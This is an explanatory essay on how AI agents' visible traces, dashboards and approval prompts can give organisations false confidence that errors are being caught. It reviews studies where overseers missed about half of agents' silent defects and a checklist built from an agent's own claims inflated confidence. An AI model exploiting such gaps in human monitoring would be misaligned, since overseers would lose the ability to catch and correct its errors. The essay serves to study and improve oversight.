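# Why observable AI agent activity can produce false assurance of oversight

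## What can be seen of an AI agent's work, and what counts as checking it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code editor. Most agents leave some visible record as they work, and many also stop to ask a person's permission. Oversight is people's ability to notice that an agent is going wrong and to stop or correct it. Failures of oversight can be hard to notice from inside an organisation because people see the record, or know that a colleague has access to it, and take this as proof that somebody is checking. They have false assurance when their confidence exceeds the actual chance that anyone would catch an error.

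### What an expense claim leaves behind

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains agents with the example of a person who asks Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to submit receipts from a business trip. Claude plans the steps (transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, categorise the expense, submit it) and checks the result of each before moving on. If the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may realise that it doesn't know the cap and ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and stops, an agent repeats this loop of planning, acting and observing until it finishes or needs a person.

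Suppose one of fourteen receipts is for a dinner in Toronto that cost 240 Canadian dollars, and the agent mistakenly files it as 240 US dollars. The expense system accepts the claim without a warning. An error like this, which causes no visible failure and passes existing checks, is a silent defect.

The traveller would see a trace, the record of the agent's steps that the product shows: plans, actions, stated reasons, summaries and screenshots. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems and identified this step-by-step display, which users can follow live or read afterwards, as one of six design patterns. For the dinner, the trace might contain a line for opening the photo, a line with "dinner, 240.00", a line for the submitted form, and a cheerful summary at the end. Real traces are often messier.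 *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, describes shopping tasks in which the agent retries searches and moves between pages without making progress. The trace includes every click, scroll and remark such as "Failed", whether or not it contributed to the answer, and users have to work out which steps did.

Agent products differ in how much they show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products based on public information, found that ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, while six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a usage limit.

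The traveller's employer usually sees a dashboard instead. Microsoft's overview page for administrators shows the number of agents, active users, sessions and requests awaiting approval, along with total running time. It also shows the percentage of sessions that "completed without errors", which is confusingly labelled "Exception rate". The documentation treats completing without errors as finishing the intended task, so the session with the Toronto dinner would count as a success if the software raised no error.

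An agent may also show approval prompts, which let a person allow its next action before it runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests approval by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In other Claude products, users can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The expense agent might show a prompt to submit 14 expenses, with a total and a button.

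### The case for keeping a record

A human assistant who files a strange expense can usually explain it a month later. Kainan and Hershman (2026) point out in *Agentic process evidence* that when an agent's session ends, there is no colleague left to ask. In software development, the version history shows what changed in the code, but not which model made the change, which tools it called or whether a person reviewed it. Kainan and Hershman propose a signed record that ties each agent session to its outcome, and argue that without one an organisation must either take each change on faith or review it as though nobody had recorded the session.

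*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) assessed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where agents are active and what they do. Visibility in this sense means that a record exists and someone could look at it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that such records help people identify problems and judge whether rules for agents work. It also says that developers can design agents to produce these records automatically, which makes agents easier to observe than human employees in some respects.

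This seems right, and nothing else in the argument counts against it. If no record of the receipt's currency remains, nobody can later find the mistake or establish who is responsible for it.

When Microsoft (2025) introduced Agent 365, it wrote that IT leaders can track every agent in the organisation, "eliminating blind spots and reducing risk". Tracking may well eliminate blind spots, but whether it reduces risk depends on what people do with what they see. The EU's AI Act covers logging and human oversight of high-risk systems separately, in Articles 12 and 14. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the oversight duty as including the ability to monitor for anomalies, interpret outputs, intervene and override. It also notes that the presence of an overseer, the person responsible for noticing and correcting errors, "does not entail reliable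 oversight".

### From a record to a correction

For the record of the Toronto dinner to be useful, the software has to capture the evidence, someone has to look at it and judge it against a requirement, and someone has to act on that judgement.

A log can list every action an agent takes and still lack the evidence that would expose an error. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send events to an employer's monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, it does so only after an administrator sets up the export, and current versions leave out prompt text, Claude's responses and tool inputs unless the organisation turns them on. With those defaults, the employer would learn that the agent called the expense tool, how long the call took and that it succeeded, but not the amount or the currency. The gap was wider in ChatGPT agent,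 which OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page states that compliance logs for business customers included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions.

Agents produce text faster than people can read it carefully. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at work. Most never proactively looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran. This may have been sensible, since they mostly delegated small tasks and reviewed the results afterwards, but it left the visible reasoning largely unread. A log can also contain approvals that no person gave at the time. Anthropic's documentation of Cowork's event fields shows that an "accept" may come from a user, a configuration rule or a hook, which is a small program that runs automatically. A separate field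 records the source of the decision, so an auditor can tell these apart, but a chart that only counts acceptances would mix them.

Looking at an agent's work becomes verification when someone judges it by comparing what the agent did with a stated requirement, using evidence that would reveal a failure. One of the interviewed developers described eyeballing the agent's reasoning and closing summary to see that "it did the right thing based on what it said". That compares the agent's work with the agent's own account of it. For the Toronto dinner, the summary and the trace would agree because both would contain the figure 240. Only someone who opened the photo and knew the rule on currencies could find the error. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a chain from a correctly interpreted request to an observed final state, and states that an agent's fluent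 explanation does not verify any link in it.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends against using the word "verified" on its own. The label should state who or what did the validating, on what evidence, how separate the validator was from the agent, and what rule determined when to stop checking. Most records include much less than this. Even in the signed record that Kainan and Hershman propose, the reviewer field is optional and holds a login or an email address, which identifies the reviewer but doesn't show what they compared with what.

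Acting on a problem requires authority and a working control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of its 30 products. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment, and an employee who has found one questionable dinner expense might reasonably hesitate to do either.

### How the losses multiply

People catch an error only if every link holds, so the chance of catching it is a product:

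P(caught) = P(recorded) × P(read, if recorded) × P(noticed, if read) × P(acted on, if noticed)

Each factor is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones did, so multiplying them is exact even if the links are not independent. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 errors in a year.

| What has to happen | Share that gets through | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The software records evidence of the error | 95% | 1,900 |
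| Someone reads that part of the record | 20% | 380 |
| The reader notices the error | 50% | 190 |
| Someone acts on it | 90% | 171 |

The company catches 171 errors out of 2,000, or about 9%. Its dashboard could truthfully show 95% coverage.

The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which here is the 20% for reading. Perfect recording would therefore add only nine catches. Reading the entire existing record would raise the number to 855 if readers stayed as attentive with five times as much to read, but they may well not.

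The 20% is a share of the errors, which is easy to confuse with a share of the pages. A finance team that reads one session in five at random will come across about a fifth of the recorded errors. A team that picks the largest claims may come across more or fewer, depending on where the errors are, and would probably never open the Toronto dinner claim.

False assurance is the gap between how much detection people believe they have and how much they have. If a team catches 9% of errors, a manager who takes 95% coverage for a 95% chance of catching a mistake is off by about 86 percentage points. The size of this gap is separate from the quality of the oversight. A team that knows it catches only 9% of errors has poor oversight but no false assurance, and it can respond by keeping the agent away from payments.

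Better visibility can widen the gap between the manager's confidence and actual detection. Suppose the same company used to record only 60% of errors, with the other three shares unchanged, and so caught about 5% of all errors. Raising coverage to 95% increases detection by about three percentage points, but if the manager's confidence follows the coverage figure, it rises by 35 points.

Coverage ends up on dashboards partly because software can count it. The share of errors that readers notice is much harder to measure, because the total includes errors that nobody noticed.

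### Before, during and after

What a person can still prevent depends on when the check takes place.

Approval before an action is the only check that can prevent it altogether, which matters most when the action can't be undone. Such actions appear to be uncommon. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude classified nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The weakness of advance approval is that the person sees only what the agent intends to do. Anthropic's Plan Mode lets users of Claude Code review and edit a whole plan before anything happens. But a plan to submit each receipt through the expense system would be correct even if the agent later entered the wrong currency in the form. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that someone who approves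 a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in its execution. They call the exchange "notification rather than control" if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks.

People also do useful work at this stage that involves no prompt. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed split tasks into small pieces that they could test separately, or wrote lists of things the agent must never delete. If software enforces such a restriction, it keeps working even when nobody is paying attention.

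Someone who watches an agent while it runs can stop it before it takes its remaining steps. Some products have a "watch mode", which requires the user to supervise the agent directly on sensitive sites such as a bank's. Feng and colleagues caution that a requirement to watch "does not guarantee meaningful attention or control". The stop control also has to work, and the product must then abort, finish or reverse any action already in progress. Two of the five browser agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gave users no way to be involved once a task had begun. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted around 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes at their January peak. Most people would not find a problem within 45 seconds, and few would watch for 45 minutes. Agents also increasingly hand parts of a task to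 subagents that work in parallel, so the watcher may have to follow several sequences of actions at once.

Review after the run has the best evidence, because the reviewer can inspect the result directly instead of relying on the agent's description. It was also the form of oversight that the interviewed developers discussed most. However, it can prevent only what has not happened yet. A finance reviewer who compares the photo of the receipt with the claim can correct the currency before the company pays, or recover the difference afterwards, and can change the agent's instructions before the next trip. But if the agent has already emailed the hotel to dispute the bill, the reviewer cannot unsend that email.

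## Do people find the errors when an agent's steps are shown to them?

The estimate that a company would catch 9% of its agents' errors assumed that a person who reads the relevant part of a record notices half the errors in it. That 50% was an illustration, but experiments have found similar rates. In two sets of experiments from 2026, people who examined the finished work of AI agents caught between 39% and 65% of the errors on average, depending on the tasks and the display. When they missed an error, they were often confident in their judgment.

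### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web for a user. Its interface shows the plan, a line of text for each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. While the agent runs, the user can also watch the browser live, edit the plan or take over. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

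In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs at once. It had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the result was wrong in one of nine pizza attempts, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. These were joint failures of the person and the agent, because participants could step in or try again at any time.

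The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price, which it did in six attempts because it could not find the actual one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers leniently accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had explicitly asked for something else.

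In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read in the log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the browser in the same interface showed only two items in the cart.

Participants complained that the trace was long, repetitive, and hard to pick up again after looking away. Some also noticed a problem and let it go. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

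The second study tested whether a shorter display would help. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. A Citation display gave the answer and a short justification, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. A Specification display listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had apparently met. It also listed the assumptions the agent had made. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the answers to completed tasks were correct. The full trace was always available beside the summary.

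| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is suggestive but not conclusive. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so only six judgements separate the best display from the worst. Each display also had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the errors in the Specification display may have been easier to find.

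For the third study, the researchers added the Specification idea to the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it highlighted the supporting text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the standard display and four with the new one. They had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. In one task, the agent calculated that a group would save $195 with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art, when the correct figure was $265.

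The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

Participants' overall accuracy was 72.9% with the old display and 77.1% with the new one, a difference below the threshold for a small effect (g = 0.18). When they correctly rejected a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one, a medium effect (g = −0.65). But when they missed an error, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.64, a large effect (g = 0.85).

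Participants made two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new display than with the old one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the paper's averages imply that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers. With the new display, participants found errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were also more confident about the 11 they missed than they had been with the old display. They were even more confident when they missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23).

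These estimates are all rough because they come from only 12 people. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, or from almost no effect to a very large one, and the interval for the time saving includes zero.

Still, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's ticks contributed to the extra confidence, which is plausible. They placed the ticks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met received a green tick. The checklist looked like the result of an inspection, but it repeated the agent's claims in a more convincing form.

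### Silent defects in working code

Checking a coding agent's work should be easier than checking a web agent's, because programmers can run the code and see what it does, while a web agent's user often has to reconstruct the answer from screenshots. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. Each solution had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

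The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of the six tasks, its code was correct. In two others, the code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the stated requirements but passed the checks. In the remaining two, the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. Participants completed two rounds of three tasks, with one task from each condition in each round. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had fared.

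The paper separates three things that people might mean by oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people believe they evaluated the agent's work. The researchers measured it by asking participants how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.
- *Behavioural oversight* is what people visibly do to evaluate the work, such as reading the code, reopening the requirements or running tests.
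- *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the defect.

An employer can measure the first with a survey and the second with logs. Measuring the third requires knowing where the defects are, and the researchers knew because they had put them there.

One task shows how participants can test code without finding its error. They had to write a function that totals a member's charges, counting approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancellations. The agent's code also ignored refunds. If a participant tests it with an approved charge of $60 and a cancelled charge of $25, it correctly returns $60. This is a sensible test of whether the code ignores cancellations, but it doesn't expose the error with refunds. If the participant instead enters an approved charge of $60 and a refund of $60, the total should be zero, but the code still returns $60. The participant then has to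 realise that $60 is wrong, correct the code and test it again.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome.

| Stage reached | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Checked something beyond the required test | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
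| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which brings the total to 28 of 71, or 39%.

The largest drop was from cases where participants checked something to cases where they checked something relevant to the defect. In 23 cases, they only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five more, they tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, as with the cancelled charge above. In another five, they had output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. A log of behavioural oversight would have recorded extra checking in 92% of cases, more than twice the share in which participants fixed the defect.

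Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had resolved a silent defect. They failed to resolve 43 of these defects, and in 34 of those cases (79%) they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for the defects they resolved and 4.12 for those they did not.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. A person who gave a higher rating than someone else had not necessarily checked more.

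Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8 when they missed it), though some of that time presumably went into fixing it. They weren't typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they caught the defect, compared with 43% where they missed it. The researchers think these pauses may reflect reading and reasoning, which keystroke counts do not capture. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the tasks where participants caught the defect from those where they missed it.

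A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only until the next correct task. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. This pattern would fit older research on how people monitor reliable machines.

That reading is open to doubt, partly because the 9% comes from only six people. Participants also resolved about 39% of the silent defects that came *before* the visible failure in a round. If the warning had merely worn off, detection should have returned to roughly that level instead of falling far below it. Either a success after a failure makes people unusually trusting, or the drop looks larger than it is because the group was small. The comparison remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but they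 too call the evidence only suggestive.

### Why sensible steps persuade people

In the second web-agent study, the most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Another thought they could have followed a similar process themselves.

Judging an answer this way is reasonable in part, because nonsensical steps are a good reason to reject an answer, and some participants did find errors by spotting a missing step. But sensible steps support an answer only to the extent that wrong answers tend to lack them. If half of an agent's answers are right, and the steps look sensible for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, then seeing sensible steps should raise a person's confidence in an answer from 50% to about 53%. Someone who treats the steps as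 proof raises it most of the way to 100%.

An agent can easily reach a wrong answer through good steps, because many errors don't change the plan. A good plan for the aquarium question is to look up the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price can still follow this plan. A flowchart of its work would have the same boxes as a flowchart of a correct answer, with the error inside one of them.

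Flawed plans can look sensible too. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying by credit card or booking a flight. The researchers scored whether people's trust in each plan matched its quality, with 1 as a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks with good plans, but only from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three with flawed plans, because most people trusted those plans as well. In one task, the plan combined two actions in a single step, and the agent then missed one of the transactions. Letting people edit the plans did not improve the match between trust and quality overall, and it made some of the good plans worse.

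Omissions are especially hard to spot, since the reader has to think of the missing step. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 people one AI-written moral judgement each, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Readers flagged 69% of the reasoning chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the sound chains, so the 39% includes some lucky guesses. A confident tone reduced detection further. The judgements concerned pictures and social situations, where people may disagree about what counts as an error, but the guessed youth price is a similar case. The trace contained a price, and nothing in the arithmetic showed that the agent had guessed it.

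The evidence on whether reasoning misleads people is mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave groups of 25 high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted slightly more than half of the wrong answers. The paper describes reasoning traces as persuasive but not informative, yet the traces did help people recognise right answers. They did not help people reject wrong ones, which is what an overseer needs most. People who saw arguments both for and against the answer accepted about 47% of the wrong ones.

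Even so, a display shouldn't necessarily hide the process. Participants in the web-agent study felt lost without it, and they went back to the original trace more often with the Specification display than with the other two. People can use the process to decide where to look, but it becomes a problem when they read it and check nothing further.

Professional developers use similar shortcuts. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, or took passing tests as a sign that the code was correct. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that "they looked legit". The researchers regard such shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the amount of work agents produce. Several developers recognised that relying on tests works only if the tests are good.

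### How far the results carry

In both sets of experiments, people who had a trace, and often the means to check the answer independently, still missed about half of the errors. It would be surprising if traces were useless, and these experiments do not show that they are, because neither set compared people who had a trace with people who had none.

The samples are small, but a larger experiment found much the same pattern. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not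 help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than having no explanation.

The percentages depend heavily on which errors researchers choose. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 9 of 12 billing defects (75%) but only 1 of 12 (8%) in a class timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes because it used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Average confidence was above 4 in both tasks. A different set of six tasks could have made the overall figure of 39% much higher or lower. Success also depended on skill, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

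Laboratory conditions also differ from ordinary work in ways that could make people either better or worse at finding errors. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so people might check more carefully when an error could have consequences for them. But half or more of the agents' results in these experiments were wrong, and participants knew their job was to evaluate them. Several people in the web-agent studies said they would put in less effort in everyday life. Real projects are also much larger than a single Python function, which can make errors harder to find.

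Newer models have also overtaken GPT-4o and GPT-5, which the second and third web-agent studies used. A current agent might well find the aquarium's youth price, but fewer errors would not by themselves make people better at noticing the ones that remain.

The most encouraging result is that participants in the coding experiment improved between rounds, resolving 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They did extra checking in about 92% of cases both times. The main change was in how often they recognised the defect, which rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain part of this, but participants had also just seen which of their first three solutions had failed. One said that the results made them suspect "a trap in the questions", so they checked more thoroughly. Someone who approves a silent defect at work may not learn about it for months, and by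 then may not remember what they checked.

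## Why does visible activity feel like control?

People who missed an agent's errors were often confident in their judgement, and a redesigned trace with ticks beside each requirement made them more confident. Psychologists have studied related kinds of misplaced confidence since the 1970s, mostly using lotteries, websites and recommendation apps. Some of the best-known findings have replicated poorly, so an explanation needs to be selective about which ones it relies on. Organisations can also mislead themselves without any psychological illusion, by collecting proof that a check exists and never asking how many problems it catches.

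### Taking part in a lottery

*The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes the most famous of Langer's six studies. Office workers bought $1 lottery tickets with pictures of football players on them. Some chose their ticket, and the experimenter chose for the others. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. People who had chosen their own wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

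Another of Langer's studies is closer to watching an agent. Some participants learned their lottery ticket's three numbers one at a time on successive days, and others learned all three at once. Langer then offered to exchange the ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of those who learned their numbers gradually, 64% kept the original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. The gradual group was also more confident of winning, although following the ticket from day to day gave them no influence over the draw.

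The finding about choice has not held up well. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people who picked their own lottery numbers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for people with assigned numbers. In a few later experiments, choosers did think their option was more likely to win, but they had already favoured it before they chose. People may ask a price as high as $8.67 because they like the player on the card or would hate to see a ticket they had sold win.

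Clark and Wohl reply that real gamblers also start from such beliefs, for instance when they play family birthdays, and that choice is only one of several things that can strengthen them. The new experiments tested choice, so they provide little evidence about Langer's gradual numbers. A related effect, in which early wins make people overrate their ability to predict chance events, has some support. *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication with a smaller effect than expected and one with mixed results.

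A lottery is also an imperfect model of oversight, because someone watching an agent can stop it. Clark and Wohl point out that poker players overrate their skill, but that this isn't strictly an illusion because skill does affect the outcome. An overseer is more like a poker player. Langer's work gives some reason to distrust the feeling of control, but it can't show how far that feeling exceeds an overseer's actual influence.

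### The appeal of visible effort

The evidence that people value work more when they can see it is stronger. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, built a mock travel website and asked 266 people to search for the same trip. Most had to wait between 10 and 60 seconds. Some saw only a progress bar, while others also saw a changing list of the sites the software was supposedly searching and the fares it had found. Both groups received identical results. People who saw the list rated the service 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar.

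In a second experiment, participants tried one site that returned results instantly and another that made them wait. When the wait was one minute, 63% preferred the slower site if it showed its work, compared with 23% if it showed a progress bar.

The amount of work behind the display seemed to matter less. In another experiment, the software searched either 3 or 36 airfare sites. Participants noticed the difference, but it did not significantly affect how much they valued the service.

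Buell and Norton also found an exception. On a mock dating website, people who watched the software search for 15 seconds and then got an unattractive match rated the service 2.47. Those who got a similar match instantly rated it 3.24. People don't seem to forgive a bad result because they watched the software work. That should help oversight when an agent fails visibly, but it wouldn't help with a defect like the Toronto dinner, where the result looks fine.

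*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found similar effects with AI chatbots. It studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one almost instantly. Across 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways, the same text won 57% of votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once, excluding ties. Visitors also called the same text incorrect more often when it appeared at once.

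This may be because text that appears gradually is easier to follow, rather than because it suggests effort. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. Slower answers received no detectable extra credit once they were appearing on the screen. But in *Watching AI Think* (2026), participants who saw a chatbot's "thinking" display commonly described the time it took as a sign of effort. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) suggests that moderate pauses can make answers seem better, but long ones risk looking inefficient.

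An agent's trace shows effort more or less continuously, so seeing it probably makes people think better of the work. None of these studies measured whether people then check the work less. The French votes come closest, because visitors were partly judging whether the answers were correct.

### Explanations and controls that do nothing

In a 1978 experiment by Langer and others, a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them copy five pages first. Sixty per cent agreed when the researcher gave no reason, and 94% agreed when the reason was being in a rush. But 93% agreed when the only reason was "because I have to make copies".

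Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, ran a similar test with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and it recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose the salad. Four of the ten who saw real explanations chose it, and so did four of the ten who saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". On most questions about trust, the median answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either kind.

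Groups of ten are too small to prove much. The empty explanations also included a promise that following the recommendation would give the best result, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. They may have believed the promise without being impressed by the reasoning.

A larger experiment supports the narrower conclusion that empty explanations can leave people as satisfied with an AI agent as useful ones do. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. After each attempt, one group got a useful explanation, such as that people with long lifespans should file later to increase their monthly payments. A second group got empty ones, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits", and a third got none. On a later test without help, the first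 group was off by 2.52 years on average, the second by 3.05 and the third by 2.87. The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, but people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people given none.

Other studies have found that explanations can reduce trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which Eurovision songs had done well, and fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus explanations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which tested software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that full explanations reduced trust compared with giving none, perhaps because they were too long or complex. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise trust in any condition, and people distrusted a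 very inaccurate classifier whatever explanation it came with. Palod and colleagues also tested one-sided arguments in favour of an AI's answer. These raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, but raised acceptance of wrong answers only from about 54% to 57%.

Not every explanation therefore reassures people. The more robust finding is that people's satisfaction with an explanation is a poor test of whether it helped.

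*The Illusion of Control: Placebo Effects of Control Settings* (Vaccaro et al., 2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. A slider that supposedly filtered posts by popularity raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, even when it shuffled the posts at random.

Hsu, Koshy, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 762 people in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. This time, the largest difference between any two conditions was equivalent to about 0.13 points. Using the fake slider raised the estimated chance that someone felt in control from 8% to 12%, but having a slider on the screen without touching it made no detectable difference. If this holds for agents, a stop button that nobody presses probably doesn't reassure people much.

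### What organisations certify

An organisation could draw the wrong conclusion from its paperwork even if every overseer had well-calibrated confidence. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that as auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other institutions, auditors increasingly examined organisations' own systems of control instead of the work itself. An auditor can't watch every operation in a hospital but can confirm that the hospital has a review procedure, a person in charge and signed forms. Organisations respond by producing evidence that auditors can check. The audit then certifies that a control system exists, and people take it as assurance about results. Power adds that people rarely ask whether audits work, and often respond to a scandal by demanding more of them.

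The company that recorded 95% of its agents' errors and caught 9% could do well in such an audit. It has logs, a dashboard and perhaps a named overseer, and an auditor could confirm all of this without learning how few errors the company caught.

Auditing a system can be useful. If good evidence shows that a sterilisation procedure prevents infections, checking that a hospital follows it is an efficient way to learn about infections. Power's criticism applies where nobody has shown that the procedure works. In the best available experiments, people who read agent traces missed about half the errors.

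Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford list ten limits of transparency in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). Two apply especially well to agents: disclosure does little if the people who receive it have no power to act on it, and too much information can hide what matters. They also argue that looking inside a system is different from understanding how it behaves or holding anyone accountable for it.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it. The policies nevertheless make it easier to justify using a flawed algorithm, Green argues, because a human is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green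 would require it to justify using one at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works.

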